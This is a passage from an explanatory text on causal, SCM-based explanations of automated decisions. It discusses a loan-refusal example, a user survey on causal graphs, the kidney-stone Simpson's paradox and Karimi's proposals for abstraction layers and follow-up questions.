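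That is much easier to follow than a set of equations. But the algorithm has no information about the asker, so Hans's doctor, who knows how old he is, gets the same sentence as a stranger. It also relies on average effects, so it can be wrong about an individual. In our main lending example, a degree raises incomes on average, but the refused graduate has a low income. This is the same pattern as Hans's good diet and bad health, so the algorithm would report that the lender refused the loan because of a low income, although the applicant has a degree. But we found earlier, from the same SCM, that this applicant would have got the loan without the degree.

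Zečević and colleagues also surveyed 22 people, who saw four everyday examples with two to four variables each. One example was about altitude and temperature, and another was about a patient's prior condition, treatment and recovery. The participants got no data and used their own experience to decide which variables affect which, in what direction, and which causes matter most.

Participants' answers fell into a few clusters, but varied more when there were more variables. Zečević and colleagues ran their algorithm on the most common graph for each example, and the explanations matched those from the true model. But a graph that a computer had learned from data led to the explanation that Hans's health was bad mostly because of his good diet. Participants probably disagreed in part because they understood words differently, since a "pre-condition" could mean a long medical history or a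 general state of health. One participant drew a loop between treatment and recovery, perhaps thinking that treatment speeds up recovery and that people who recover need less treatment.

The medical example came from real data on kidney stones, in which stone size affects the choice of treatment. No participant drew an arrow from the patient's condition to the treatment.

| Recovery rate | Open surgery | Alternative procedure |
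|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% | 87% |
| Large stones | 73% | 69% |
| All patients | 78% | 83% |

Open surgery does better for both small and large stones but worse overall, because roughly three quarters of the patients who received it had large stones, compared with under a quarter of the others. A patient who saw only the totals and shared the participants' graph would have good reason to reject the advice that open surgery works better. To be convinced, the patient would need to hear about the missing arrow, which Halpern and Pearl's general definition allows an explanation to include.

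The survey is evidence that people can express some of their causal beliefs as a graph, which could help an explainer find out what they already think. It can't show whether people understand a correct model they are given, because nobody in the survey read an explanation and then had to use it. To find that out, researchers would have to give people a true model, or sentences generated from it, and test whether they could predict new decisions, notice the predictor's mistakes or choose an action that works.

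In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn that even an explanation that is faithful to the model misleads anyone who misinterprets it. They therefore treat understandability and fidelity as separate qualities. People may also find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they expected, so choosing explanations by how clear they seem could introduce bias. Bjøru and colleagues think causal explanations in familiar terms need fewer instructions, because people already explain things to each other causally.

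People can still misread these answers. The method gives the probability that a change would have been sufficient to produce a different output, and an applicant might take that probability as a promise about a future application.

### Objects, forces and reasonable people

Karimi also considers the objection that SCMs represent human thinking poorly. Psychologists describe much of human reasoning in terms of intuitive theories. In everyday physics, for example, people think about objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction. People also ask what would have happened if an object hadn't been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Karimi grants that such questions are hard to express in an SCM, whose variables typically stand for particular events or predefined states.

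Suppose we model a billiard table with a variable for each ball's position at each moment. We can't remove the red ball by setting its position, because every value puts it somewhere on the table. We have to add a variable for whether the ball is there, and change the equations for every ball it could hit. If someone asks about an extra ball, we need more variables. A person who knows how balls collide can think about both cases without building a new model, because the same rule applies to any number of balls.

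This doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only queries written in the model's variables. For any fixed set of balls, a program that computes each moment from the one before is an acyclic SCM, and it determines what would happen after any shot. But the person's knowledge is more like a method for writing such models than like any one of them. Stating the rule also takes far fewer words than listing equations for every pair of balls, since ten balls make 45 pairs.

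An applicant might ask whether a reasonable loan officer would have approved the loan. We can replace the lender's rule with the officer's and solve the equations again, but somebody first has to decide what a reasonable officer would do. People who agree on every equation can disagree about that, just as they can about the ranking of normal and abnormal worlds.

Karimi proposes giving SCMs layers of abstraction that match how people organise their knowledge, perhaps combined with symbolic reasoning. He accepts that this is unfinished, and that critics may be right to look for other tools, such as probabilistic programs or models based on physics. Layers would help us describe billiard balls instead of pixels. But a causal abstraction of the kind described earlier relates one fixed set of variables to another, so on its own it doesn't provide a rule that applies to any number of objects,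 or a standard of reasonableness.

Karimi also recommends letting people ask follow-up questions and correct the model, partly to find out which level of detail suits them. He leaves the question of which kinds of causal query help which people to future research. A conversation would also be a practical way for a lender to learn what an applicant knows. For example, an applicant who replies "But I've never missed a payment" shows the lender which fact to check, and perhaps explain, next.
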